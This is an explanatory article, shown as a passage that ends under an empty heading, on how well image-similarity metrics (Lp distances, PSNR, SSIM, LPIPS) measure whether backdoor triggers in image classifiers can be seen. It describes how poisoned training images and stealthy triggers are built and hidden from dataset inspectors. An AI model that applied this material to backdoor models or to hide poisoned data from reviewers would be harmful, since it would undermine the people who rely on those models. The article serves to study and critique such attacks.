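# How well image-similarity metrics measure the visibility of backdoor triggers

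## What does it mean to call a trigger invisible, and invisible to whom?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to sort images into fixed classes, such as types of traffic sign or the faces of different employees. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The classifier works normally on ordinary images, but when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it outputs the class the attacker chose. Researchers who introduce new triggers often call them invisible or imperceptible, and cite as evidence scores from image-similarity metrics, which are formulas that compare a changed image with its original. Whether the scores support that claim depends on what "invisible" means and who is supposed to be looking.

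### A backdoor, step by step

A standard example of a trigger is a yellow sticky note. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some training photographs of U.S. traffic signs, put a yellow square about the size of a Post-it on the stop signs, and changed the label on those copies to "speed limit". They then trained a classifier on the original and altered photographs together. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a classifier trained without the altered copies, so a customer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

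A poisoned image is a manipulated photograph in the training set. A triggered image is a photograph that carries the trigger when the trained model receives it, like the one from outside the office. The 90.3% is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) counts only images whose true class is not the target class, because a speed-limit sign classified as a speed-limit sign doesn't show that the attack worked.

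The poisoned images in *BadNets* are stop signs with the wrong label, which is an obvious weakness. Turner and colleagues showed that such mistakes take little work to find. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, used a simple classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images to pick out those whose labels fitted worst, and inspected them by eye. About 20 of the 300 worst were poisoned, and several were plainly mislabelled. In a clean-label attack, each manipulated training image keeps its correct label, which makes it far harder to detect, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).

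Somebody still has to check that the picture matches the label. When Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-created several attacks that were supposed to produce natural-looking, correctly labelled images, the results included a cat distorted beyond recognition and an aeroplane buried in noise. (Both came from poisoning methods that use no trigger, but the lesson carries over.)

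### What a viewer sees

The simplest kind of trigger is a small patch. On the tiny photographs used in many benchmarks, it is a black-and-white checkered square a few pixels wide in one corner, and the rest of the image is unchanged. A viewer who has seen the patch in two images can easily spot it in a third.

A blended trigger is a second picture laid faintly over the whole photograph. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea using the cartoon cat Hello Kitty, which later researchers have also used. Noise triggers also cover the whole image but have no recognisable shape, and look like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Some triggers in this family instead form a regular pattern of soft stripes.

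Other triggers add no content to the picture. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the whole picture slightly and smoothly, so that a straight edge may bow or a letter lean. Nguyen and Tran argue that people are excellent at spotting a thing that does not belong in a picture but bad at recognising small geometric changes. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the colour depth, which leaves fewer distinct shades. A large reduction breaks smooth areas such as sky into unnatural-looking regions, which dithering softens by scattering dots that imitate the missing shades. An Instagram-style photo filter recolours the whole picture, changing nearly every pixel but leaving every object where it was.

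Some triggers are plainly visible everyday objects. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing sunglasses, a bandana, coloured dot stickers, temporary tattoos, white tape or clip-on earrings. A viewer would easily see the sunglasses but wouldn't find them suspicious. To avoid suspicion, the object has to suit the scene. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, put a tennis ball next to a chihuahua, and noted that a bird would look plausible in a picture with sky but not in one taken underwater.

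Researchers disagree about which triggers people can see. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, thought existing triggers were not stealthy and proposed a more natural one that resembles a reflection in a window. Nguyen and Tran grouped that reflection with the patch, blended and striped triggers and called them all unnatural and easy to spot. Wang, Zhai and Ma then wrote that Nguyen and Tran's own warping trigger was still perceptible. Each team considered the earlier triggers visible but not its own. They disagree partly because they are not all claiming the same thing.

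### One word, three claims

"Invisible" can mean that a viewer cannot tell an image with the trigger from the original, that the image looks natural to someone who has never seen the original, or that someone looking for manipulated images would not flag it.

Sameness with the original is the reading that turns most easily into a number. Wang and colleagues write it as

V(T(x), x) < t,

where x is the original image, T(x) is the same image with the trigger, V is some measure of the difference between them, and t is a threshold. Xiang and colleagues do much the same: their imperceptible pattern is an addition to the image whose Lp distance, a measure of the size of a pixel change, stays under a set limit. In both cases the number defines imperceptibility. It is not evidence that people fail to see the trigger, and would become so only if somebody had shown that the threshold matches human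 eyes. Wang and colleagues themselves object that Lp distances and SSIM, a metric that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, do not align with human vision.

Papers still cite similarity scores as evidence that triggers are invisible, despite the objection to doing so. *IU* (2026) calls triggers "visually imperceptible" based on PSNR values between 26 and 34, compared with about 19 for an older trigger. PSNR expresses pixel error in decibels, and a higher value means the image is closer to the original. But *IU* also describes its trigger at a PSNR of 28 as "minimally visible", which is a weaker claim than invisible.

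In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) object that most attacks equate stealth with having no obvious difference from the original image, even though nobody compares the two during an attack. Their own trigger is a visible object that fits the scene, such as a red flower in a photograph of a dog. Their objection is slightly overstated, since the owner of a dataset may well have kept the originals. For anyone without them, what matters is whether the flower looks as if it belongs in the photograph.

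Whether people notice a change to an image can depend on whether they have the original for comparison. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, showed computer-science students images from 20 published attacks, half of them backdoor attacks. Viewers who had the original alongside noticed an Instagram filter 98.6% of the time, while those without it flagged the filtered pictures in only 33% to 39% of cases. Calling the filter "invisible" is therefore false if the word means that the image cannot be told from its original, but right more often than not if it means that a viewer without the original would let the image pass. The paper uses "invisibility" for the lack of a noticeable change and "visual benignness" for an image's consistency with what people expect of normal pictures.

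A wrong label can also expose a poisoned image whose trigger is hard to see. Xiang and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work, a photograph of an aeroplane with one altered pixel and the label "bird". Few people would find the pixel, even with the original next to it, but anyone who read the label would flag the image at once.

The claims are loosely related. An image that cannot be told from its original looks as natural as the original, but an image can also look natural and visibly differ from its original, as the filter shows. Whether an inspector flags an image also depends on the label, the instructions, the other images the inspector has seen, and what the clean images look like. The students in *Hide and Seek* flagged a fair number of untouched photographs, partly because small benchmark images are often blurred or have odd edges.

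*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested the last claim on 20 people, who were told what triggers typically look like and then asked to pick the one poisoned image out of each group of five. They did no better than guessing. They did not see the originals, so the study tested whether an inspector would pick out a poisoned image, but not whether the same people would have seen a difference with the original beside it.

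### Who is looking

*Hide and Seek* tested viewers under three conditions, each representing a kind of person who might inspect images in practice.

In informed inspection, the viewer can compare the image with the original. The viewer is most likely a dataset owner checking for tampering. Any visible difference, however harmless it looks, makes the image suspect because there should be none.

In knowledgeable inspection, the viewer has other clean images from the same dataset but not the original of the suspect image. An auditor might be in this position. The auditor knows roughly what the dataset's traffic-sign photographs look like, including their usual blur, and can judge the suspect image against that.

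In referenceless inspection, the viewer can only judge whether a picture looks odd compared with pictures in general. Liu and colleagues have in mind a novice who downloads a ready-made model from the internet and has little or no access to its training data.

Claims of invisibility are usually accompanied by Lp distances, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. All of these are full-reference metrics, meaning that they compare a changed image with its original, so an auditor without the originals could not compute them. They are directly relevant to only one of the claims, that the image cannot be told from its original, and even there they measure the size of the difference rather than whether a person would see it. They also don't account for the image's label or whether the scene makes sense, so a bird pasted into an underwater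 photograph may score no worse than the same bird pasted into a sky.

The metrics match the situation of only one inspector, the owner who has the original images, and that owner has the least need to inspect images by eye. A computer can compare the files and will find a single changed pixel as surely as a yellow square. The metrics may still indicate indirectly what other inspectors would notice, since a very small change gives anyone little to see, but experiments are needed to show how well they do so.

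### Why hide a trigger at all

The usual reason for making a trigger invisible is that people might look at the training data. Chen and colleagues wanted a trigger that even someone examining the poisoned images would struggle to notice, so that the images would be less likely to be removed and other attackers wouldn't discover the trigger and use it themselves. Xiang and colleagues mention only "possible occasional human inspection".

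Visual stealth is best seen as an advantage whose value depends on whether anyone inspects the images, and often nobody does. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, studied models that learn from images and captions scraped from the web and used without human review. Using a plainly visible checkered patch, they reached an attack success rate of 50% after poisoning 0.01% of the training set, around 300 images in 3 million. Schwarzschild and colleagues likewise note that proper vetting is often infeasible for millions of images, and that getting past automated checks may matter more in many settings than looking like the original. In the related field of adversarial examples, where an attacker alters an image to fool a model that nobody has poisoned, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports a search that found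 no compelling example of a real product or service that could be attacked only with an indistinguishable change, although a less noticeable attack would often have helped the attacker, for instance by being easier to deny.

The people who might see a trigger also differ between training and use. A poisoned image stays in a dataset with its label, perhaps for years, and annotators and auditors can compare it with thousands of others. A triggered image appears once, in front of a camera or in an upload, and perhaps only passers-by or an operator will see it, if anyone does. The yellow Post-it would look suspicious in a folder of stop signs labelled "speed limit", but on a street it looks like litter.

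Some attacks need to hide the trigger only from people who inspect the training images, or only from people who see the images given to the finished model. Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who does all the training and hands over a finished model. The customer never receives the poisoned training images, so the warp that serves as the trigger needs to be invisible only in images given to the finished model. Turner and colleagues point to cases in which the trigger can be fully visible once the model is in use, and only the training images have to look innocent.

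The two kinds of image may not even look alike. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) describe an attack in which the poisoned images look natural and have correct labels, and the visible patch appears only on triggered images. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) prints clean, poisoned and triggered images in separate columns, so readers can judge each kind separately. For such an attack, a similarity score for the poisoned images does not measure how visible the patch is, and a score for the triggered images does not measure what a dataset auditor would see. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this asymmetry in several of the ten attacks they measured, which change the training images less than the test images. They ask anyone who reports a similarity score to state which of the two they measured.

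## How are Lp distances, PSNR and SSIM computed?

Each metric compares an original image with a changed one, either poisoned or triggered, as two lists of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, the amounts of red, green and blue. These are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers often divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. A 32×32 image, a common size in benchmarks, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If xᵢ is the i-th value of the original and yᵢ is the corresponding value in the changed image, then dᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ is the difference between them. Lp distances, mean squared error and PSNR depend on the images only through these differences. SSIM also depends on how bright and how varied the original image is.

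### Lp distances

The general formula is

Lp = (Σ |dᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where Σ means "add up over all values" and p is a number the researcher picks. Papers on triggers use these cases:

- L0 = the number of values for which dᵢ is not zero
- L1 = Σ |dᵢ|
- L2 = √(Σ dᵢ²)
- L∞ = the largest |dᵢ|

(L0 does not really follow from the formula, but the name has stuck.)

L0 counts the values that changed, regardless of how much each one changed, so it is small for a patch and large for invisible noise across the whole image. L1 adds up the absolute differences, so one change of 0.8 counts as much as 80 changes of 0.01. L2 squares the differences before adding them, so one change of 0.8 counts as much as 6,400 changes of 0.01. L∞ is the largest change, so it is the same whether one value changes by 0.8 or every value does.

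None of these distances depends on where the changes are. If the changes made by a square patch were scattered over the whole picture as specks, every Lp distance would stay the same. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) raised this as an objection to the whole family in *Image Quality Assessment*, the paper that introduced SSIM. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend strongly on one another, and that dependence carries information about the shapes of objects, but an Lp distance treats errors at different places as unrelated.

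Lp distances also depend on units. L1, L2 and L∞ are 255 times larger on the 0-to-255 scale than on the 0-to-1 scale. Some researchers then divide by the size of the image, as Liu and colleagues do throughout *Hide and Seek*. One of their attacks is allowed to change each value by up to 8 out of 255, which is an undivided L∞ of 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, but they report it as 0.003. Anyone who compared that with an undivided L∞ from another paper would think the noise was ten times fainter than it was.

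### Mean squared error and PSNR

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences,

MSE = (1/N) Σ dᵢ²,

where N is the number of values. PSNR puts it on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE).

In the PSNR formula, MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, which is 1 or 255 depending on the scale. PSNR rises by 10 dB when the mean squared error falls to a tenth of its value, and by about 6 dB when every pixel difference is halved.

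Because MAX is constant, PSNR falls whenever MSE rises, so the two metrics rank individual images the same way. L2 also gives this ranking when the images are the same size, because MSE = L2² / N. If a paper reports L2 for a single image, also reporting PSNR adds no information.

Average MSE and average PSNR can rank methods differently, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. In *Hide and Seek*, two methods of adding noise to fool an unpoisoned model, FGSM and SmoothFool, had average MSEs of 59.2 and 65.3 on the 0-to-255 scale, which puts FGSM's images closer to the originals. But their average PSNRs were 30.4 and 34.4 dB, which puts SmoothFool's closer. FGSM changes nearly every value by nearly the same amount, and its MSE of 59.2 converts directly to 30.4 dB. SmoothFool's MSE would convert to 30.0 dB if its error were the same in every image. Its average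 of 34.4 dB means that the error varied widely, and the images it barely changed raised the average PSNR. An image identical to its original has an MSE of 0 and an infinite PSNR, so a single one makes the average infinite. *MSIQ* (2026), a paper on enlarging images, had 95 such images.

That paper also measured how much the scores change when an image is resized before comparison, which is necessary if the two images differ in size because full-reference metrics need matching dimensions. PSNR differed by a median of 5.3 dB depending on the resizing method. The choice of MAX can cause similar gaps. Some software stores pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles every difference, so if MAX stays at 1, PSNR drops by 6 dB for the same picture. *Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution of Adriatic Sea Oceanographic Fields* (2026) uses this convention and warns that its values therefore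 look about 6 dB worse than usual.

### A small patch against faint noise

Suppose a 3×3 patch on a 32×32 colour image changes all 27 values it covers by 0.8, which is close to turning dark pixels light. On another copy of the image, every value moves up or down by 8/255, or about 0.031, which makes a faint grain.

The patch has an L1 of 27 × 0.8 = 21.6 and an L2 of 0.8 × √27 = 4.16. Its squared differences add up to 17.28, so the MSE is 17.28 / 3,072 = 0.0056 and the PSNR is 22.5 dB. For the grain, L1 is 3,072 × 0.031 = 96.4, L2 is 1.74 and PSNR is 30.1 dB. The table also gives the metrics for the same two changes on a 224×224 image, a common size for larger photographs.

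| Change | Image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 32×32 | 27 | 21.6 | 4.16 | 0.8 | 0.0056 | 22.5 dB |
| Grain of 8/255 | 32×32 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | 0.00098 | 30.1 dB |
| 3×3 patch | 224×224 | 27 | 21.6 | 4.16 | 0.8 | 0.00011 | 39.4 dB |
| Grain of 8/255 | 224×224 | 150,528 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0.031 | 0.00098 | 30.1 dB |

On the small image, the grain's L1 distance is more than four times the patch's, but the patch's L2 distance is more than twice the grain's. The order reverses because L2 squares the differences before adding them, which gives more weight to the patch's few large differences. A paper can therefore make its trigger look better than a rival's by choosing the distance that favors it, even if every number it reports is correct.

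The grain in the table is close to a real case. Liu and colleagues ran FGSM with the same limit of 8 levels and got a PSNR of 30.4 dB. If every value had moved the full 8 levels, the PSNR would have been 30.1 dB. The small difference probably arises because a value already close to black or white can't always move that far.

The patch is the same nine pixels on the large image as on the small one, with the same Lp distances, but its PSNR has risen by 17 dB. The larger image has 49 times as many pixels, nearly all unchanged, and they dilute the error. The grain's PSNR doesn't move, because the grain grows with the image. As a result the ranking by PSNR flips, and so does the ranking by L2: on the small image the patch is the larger change, on the large image the grain is. The two draw level on an image about 77 pixels on a side. PSNRs from images of different sizes are therefore hard to compare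 when one of the triggers is a patch. (If the patch grew in proportion to the image, its PSNR would stay put.)

A limit on L∞ distance also sets a minimum PSNR. If no value changes by more than 8/255, PSNR cannot fall below 30.1 dB. However, a PSNR of 30.1 dB does not guarantee a small L∞ distance. Changing a 7×7 square from black to white, the largest change pixels allow, gives that PSNR on a 224×224 image, as does changing a single pixel from black to white on a 32×32 image.

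### SSIM in one window

Wang and colleagues wanted a measure that would separate changes with the same squared error but a different look. SSIM compares the two images in small windows. In each window it uses five quantities: the mean brightness of the original and of the changed version (μ₁ and μ₂), their standard deviations (σ₁ and σ₂), which stand for contrast, and their covariance (σ₁₂), which is high if both versions get lighter and darker in the same places. From these come three terms:

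luminance = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

contrast = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

structure = (σ₁₂ + C₂/2) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₂/2)

Multiplying them gives the formula that most papers print:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)].

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable when a window is very dark or uniform. They equal (0.01 × L)² and (0.03 × L)², where L is the range of pixel values, so on a 0-to-1 scale they are 0.0001 and 0.0009. The result is 1 only if the windows are identical. It usually lies between 0 and 1 but can be negative, down to nearly −1, when one window is light where the other is dark.

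Brightening every pixel by 0.1 in a window with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the mean to 0.6. The standard deviation and the covariance don't change, so the contrast and structure terms both equal 1. The luminance term is 0.6001 / 0.6101, so SSIM is 0.98.

If we instead add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, unrelated to the picture, the mean stays at 0.5 and the luminance term is 1. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, while the covariance stays at 0.01. SSIM is then (0.02 + 0.0009) / (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.0009), or 0.68. Most of the loss comes from the structure term, which is 0.72; the contrast term is 0.94.

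Both changes have an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of exactly 20 dB. An identity in *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical review of the metric, makes it easy to see why:

MSE = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂.

MSE can be written using the same five quantities as SSIM. It sums them, so an error of 0.01 from brightness adds as much to the total as one from lost structure. SSIM puts brightness in a separate term, where a moderate shift on a mid-grey background lowers the score very little. *QICOM* (2026), which tests software for medical images, found the same pattern on an artificial test image. MSE rose with noise, blur and changes in brightness, while SSIM fell with noise and blur but stayed closer to 1 when only the brightness changed.

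How much a change lowers SSIM also depends on the image beneath it. The grain of 8/255 gives an SSIM of 0.96 in the window above, which already has some texture, but 0.48 in a perfectly flat window, such as a patch of clear sky. Wang and colleagues intended this, since texture hides noise from people too. The effect of a brightness shift similarly depends on the original brightness. A shift of 0.1 lowers SSIM by 0.02 at a mean of 0.5, but by 0.40 at a mean of 0.05.

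*Understanding SSIM* argues that the formula overdoes this for dark images. A uniform black image and one that is lighter by 2 levels out of 255 are hard to tell apart, yet their SSIM is 0.62, whereas the same difference near white scores almost 1. An image 26 levels above black already scores about 0.01 against black, so the score can barely fall further over the remaining nine-tenths of the range. The review also considers a checkerboard of single black and white pixels. Swapping the colours gives an SSIM of −0.996, although both boards may look like the same grey from a normal distance. Shifting the board sideways by one pixel has the same effect, so fine texture that moves slightly can produce a very low score. These images are artificial, and the review accepts that SSIM often finds differences that people also see.

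### Quality is not visibility

Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of boats in five ways, all with the same MSE of 210 on the 0-to-255 scale (a PSNR of 24.9 dB). SSIM was 0.99 after brightening, 0.92 after contrast stretching, 0.77 after adding scattered black and white specks, 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after heavy JPEG compression. In a harsher test, they took a noisy crop of the picture, with an SSIM of 0.30, and searched by computer for the images with the highest and lowest SSIM at the same squared error. The search reached 0.93 and −0.54. The image with the highest SSIM kept the local structure of the original, while the one with the lowest had lost it, with light and dark reversed in places.

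PSNR alone cannot distinguish these pictures. Wang and colleagues wrote that a viewer could easily see the difference between the contrast-stretched boat picture and the original, but they considered its high SSIM score correct because the picture was still good. They also listed the confusion of visible error with lost quality among the faults of older metrics. They meant a high SSIM to indicate that an image had kept its quality, so an attack paper that cites it as proof of invisibility is using it for something they did not claim.

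In the SSIM paper's main test, people rated the quality of 344 images on a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent". The images were made by compressing 29 photographs with JPEG or JPEG2000. SSIM predicted the ratings better than PSNR did. The raters did not judge whether two images differed, and none of the images contained a patch or a warp.

Critics have also questioned how much SSIM adds to squared error. *Understanding SSIM* cites earlier work that compared SSIM without its constants to an MSE computed in the same local windows, and found that one accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the other. This is compatible with the boats example. Adding more and more noise to one photograph makes both measures steadily worse, so either will do. But the two can rank images differently when the changes are of different kinds, as they are with backdoor triggers.

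### From windows to one score

The original method slides an 11×11-pixel window across the image one pixel at a time. It weights the pixels in each window by a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, so those near the centre count more than those at the edge. The reported SSIM is the unweighted average over all window positions.

Some attack papers describe SSIM differently. *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) defines the means and variances over the whole image and mentions no window. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) splits the image into blocks and averages over them. The code may not have followed the printed formula, since standard software averages over windows. But computing SSIM over the whole image can give a very different result from averaging it over windows. Suppose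 an image has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere, and its left half is brightened by 0.1 and its right half darkened by 0.1. Over the whole image, the mean is unchanged and the variance doubles, as with the noise above, so the global SSIM is 0.68. In nearly every local window, the change is only a uniform shift in brightness, so the average over windows is about 0.97 on a 224×224 image.

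On a 32×32 image it is about 0.93, because a larger share of the windows straddle the line between the halves. SSIM is generally less local on small images. The photographs in the original test were typically 768×512 pixels, and Wang and colleagues halved their dimensions before computing SSIM, so the window spanned about 3% of the width. On a 32-pixel image it spans a third. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, does not compute a score for images smaller than 11×11.

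The windows also make the score depend on where a patch is. An 11×11 window fits into a 32×32 image in 22 × 22 = 484 positions. A 3×3 patch in the middle of the image touches 169 of them. The same patch right in a corner, where benchmark triggers often appear, touches 9. Even if the similarity fell to 0 in all nine, the average would still be 0.98. In most pictures it won't fall that far, because the only window that contains the whole patch has the patch in its corner, where the bell curve gives it 0.2% of the total weight. PSNR is the same for both positions, and a viewer would hardly see the two changes as different in size.

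A smaller window makes SSIM less sensitive to a patch in the middle of the image. With 7×7 windows, the central patch overlaps 12% of the window positions instead of 35%. No single window size is correct. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, explain that small windows give noisy estimates because they contain few pixels, while large ones blur together largely unrelated parts of the picture. When they compared SSIM with people's ratings of image quality, windows 15 to 20 pixels wide worked well on two general collections of pictures, and windows 7 to 15 pixels wide did best on compressed pictures. All of those pictures were larger than a 32×32 benchmark image.

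### The same name on different calculations

Most researchers compute SSIM with a software library, and libraries implement it differently. In scikit-image, a common Python library, the default window is 7 pixels wide, according to *Image Thresholding* (2026), and all its pixels have equal weight. The library's documentation lists three settings that a user must change to match Wang and colleagues. With the default settings, the corner patch gets 18% of the weight in a 7×7 window that contains it, compared with 0.2% in the original method. Programs also handle image borders differently. Some use only windows that fit inside the image, while others pad the image with extra pixels so that a window can be centred anywhere. Kornia, another library, offers both options. With padding, a bell-curve window centred on the corner patch would give it nearly half the weight.

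Venkataramanan and colleagues called SSIM a "bendable ruler" for this reason. They ran a dozen public versions with default settings and found that the scores for the same image usually differed slightly. The versions differed more in how well they agreed with human ratings, measured by a rank correlation that is 1 when the metric and the viewers put the images in the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on a collection with five kinds of distortion, and from 0.61 to 0.76 on one with 24 kinds.

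SSIM's constants are easy to overlook, but they can change the score substantially. *Deep Slice Interpolation for Reducing Through-Plane Anisotropy and Noise in Head CT* (2026) compared the usual factor of 0.03 in C₂ with 0.4, and found that the larger factor pushed SSIM towards 1 in windows with little texture. For the faint grain on clear sky, using 0.4 would raise the score from 0.48 to 0.99. A wrong pixel range can inflate the constants even more. If a program assumes values from 0 to 255 but receives values from 0 to 1, the constants dominate the calculation, and the noisy window that should score 0.68 scores 0.9998. A near-perfect SSIM alongside a mediocre PSNR is a reason to check for this mistake.

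SSIM programs also differ in how they handle colour. Wang and colleagues computed SSIM on brightness alone. Leaving out colour made little difference for their compressed images, but they warned that it might not be safe in general. Many programs still convert both images to grey first, while others score brightness and two colour channels separately, then combine the scores with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In the usual grey conversion, blue makes up only about 11% of the grey value, so a change of 0.1 in every blue value becomes a change of about 0.01 in grey. *Understanding SSIM* gives 0.99 as the level that people usually take to mean "indistinguishable", and shows pairs of plain colours that score about 0.99 after conversion to grey but look clearly different. A photo filter that shifts hues but keeps light areas light and dark areas dark could therefore get a nearly perfect score from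 a program that converts to grey, even though a viewer would see that the whole picture has changed colour.

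## How does LPIPS compare two images?

LPIPS measures the distance between a neural network's responses to two images, using a network that has already learned to recognise objects in photographs. PSNR and SSIM are instead computed from pixel values. Zhang, Isola and colleagues proposed LPIPS in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) because the older metrics often did not match people's judgements of which images look alike. Backdoor researchers soon adopted it, and Li and colleagues used it as one of their two definitions of invisibility to human users.

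### From two images to one distance

The network processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a grid, and each position in the grid holds a list of numbers called features. A feature is the response of one detector at that place in the image. Detectors in early layers respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers respond to textures and parts of objects. Zhang and colleagues used five layers of AlexNet, which have 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 features per position. They also made versions with VGG, a larger network, and SqueezeNet, a very small one.

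The calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the original and the changed image through the network and record the features at each chosen layer.
2. At each position, scale the list of features so that its squares add up to 1.
3. Subtract one list from the other, multiply each difference by a fixed weight for that feature, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in the layer.
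5. Add the averages of the layers.

As a formula, this is

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ₗᵢⱼ − ŷₗᵢⱼ)‖²,

where x̂ₗᵢⱼ and ŷₗᵢⱼ are the scaled features of the two images at layer l and position (i, j), wₗ is the list of weights for that layer, ⊙ means "multiply item by item", and Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of the grid. Identical images score 0.

Suppose a position has only two features, which are 3 and 4 in the original image and 4 and 3 in the changed one. Scaling turns the original pair into 0.6 and 0.8 and the changed pair into 0.8 and 0.6. If both weights are 1, the squared differences add up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. LPIPS ignores the overall strength of the features at a position, so halving both original features, to 1.5 and 2, would give a distance of 0, because they also scale to 0.6 and 0.8.

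### Fitting the weights to people's choices

To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected human judgements. They cut 64×64-pixel squares out of photographs, distorted each square in two ways, and asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which version was closer to the original. People took about three seconds per choice. The full collection contains about 484,000 judgements. The distortions include noise, blur, compression, colour shifts, warps and the output of various neural networks. Some of these resemble triggers, but none is a small pasted square.

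The researchers used about 300,000 of the choices to fit the weights. For each original, they computed the distance to both distorted versions, and a small extra network used the two distances to predict which version people would pick. They adjusted the weights until the predictions matched the choices as closely as possible. They did not change the image classifier, so the fitting changed only 1,152 weights for AlexNet or 1,472 for VGG. About half of the AlexNet weights became zero, including 80% of those in the first layer. A change that affects only the features with zero weight adds nothing to the score.

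Five people judged each of the squares set aside for testing. If four of them preferred one version, a metric that agreed with them scored 80%, and one that disagreed scored 20%. Guessing would average 50%. Across six test sets, a typical person would score 73.9%. L2 distance scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%, while LPIPS scored 69.8% with AlexNet, 69.2% with VGG and 70.0% with SqueezeNet.

Most of that improvement came from the features, since AlexNet scored 68.9% even with all its features weighted equally. LPIPS had a larger lead over SSIM on ordinary distortions such as noise, blur and warps (73.9% with AlexNet, against 60.3%), but it had been fitted to these kinds of distortion. Retraining all of AlexNet raised its score on them to 77.7%, but lowered its score on the output of real image-processing software, which it had not trained on.

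Evidence from other collections is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that plain AlexNet features performed almost as well as the best metric on an established set of image-quality ratings. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024), which introduces a rival metric based on models of human vision, calls LPIPS's performance on such sets "underwhelming".

### Closer to the original, or indistinguishable from it?

Each choice records which of two versions the person judged closer to the original, but not whether they could see a difference. They have to pick one even if both changes are glaring or they see no change in either version.

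The scale of LPIPS distances is also arbitrary. If all distances were twice as large, the small extra network could adjust and predict the same choices. Nothing in the fitting sets a distance at which a change becomes visible.

Zhang and colleagues tested visibility separately and used the results to check metrics, not to fit the weights. They showed an original and a distorted version for one second each, with a quarter-second gap between them, then asked whether the two were the same. People called 27.9% of the distorted pairs the same. Metrics that did well on the first test generally did well on this one too (a correlation of 0.93 across metrics), so LPIPS probably carries some information about visibility. But the test measured only whether pairs with smaller distances were more often mistaken for identical, and it gave no cutoff for visibility. Viewers also had to rely on memory, whereas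 a dataset owner can compare the two images side by side for as long as necessary.

Some papers still apply a cutoff to LPIPS scores. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives 0.5 as the score above which people are generally thought to notice a change. In the same paper, the *BadNets* patch, the *WaNet* warp and a blended trigger all score below 0.11. Any viewer can spot the *BadNets* patch, so a score below 0.5 doesn't show that a change is invisible.

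The value of 0.5 looks even stranger next to an example in the documentation of another program, Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)*. The example compares pairs of images filled with unrelated random noise, which score about 0.10 with SqueezeNet. The PSNR of such a pair would be around 8 dB, which is very poor. The low LPIPS makes some sense because two squares of random noise have much the same texture, even though hardly any of their pixels match.

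LPIPS captures some features of human vision. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Mantiuk, 2025) tested 34 metrics and found that LPIPS could predict contrast masking, the effect that makes a faint pattern harder to see on a busy background. The metrics generally failed to reproduce contrast constancy, which is people's tendency to see fine and coarse patterns of equal contrast as about equally strong once the patterns are clearly visible.

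### Settings that change the score

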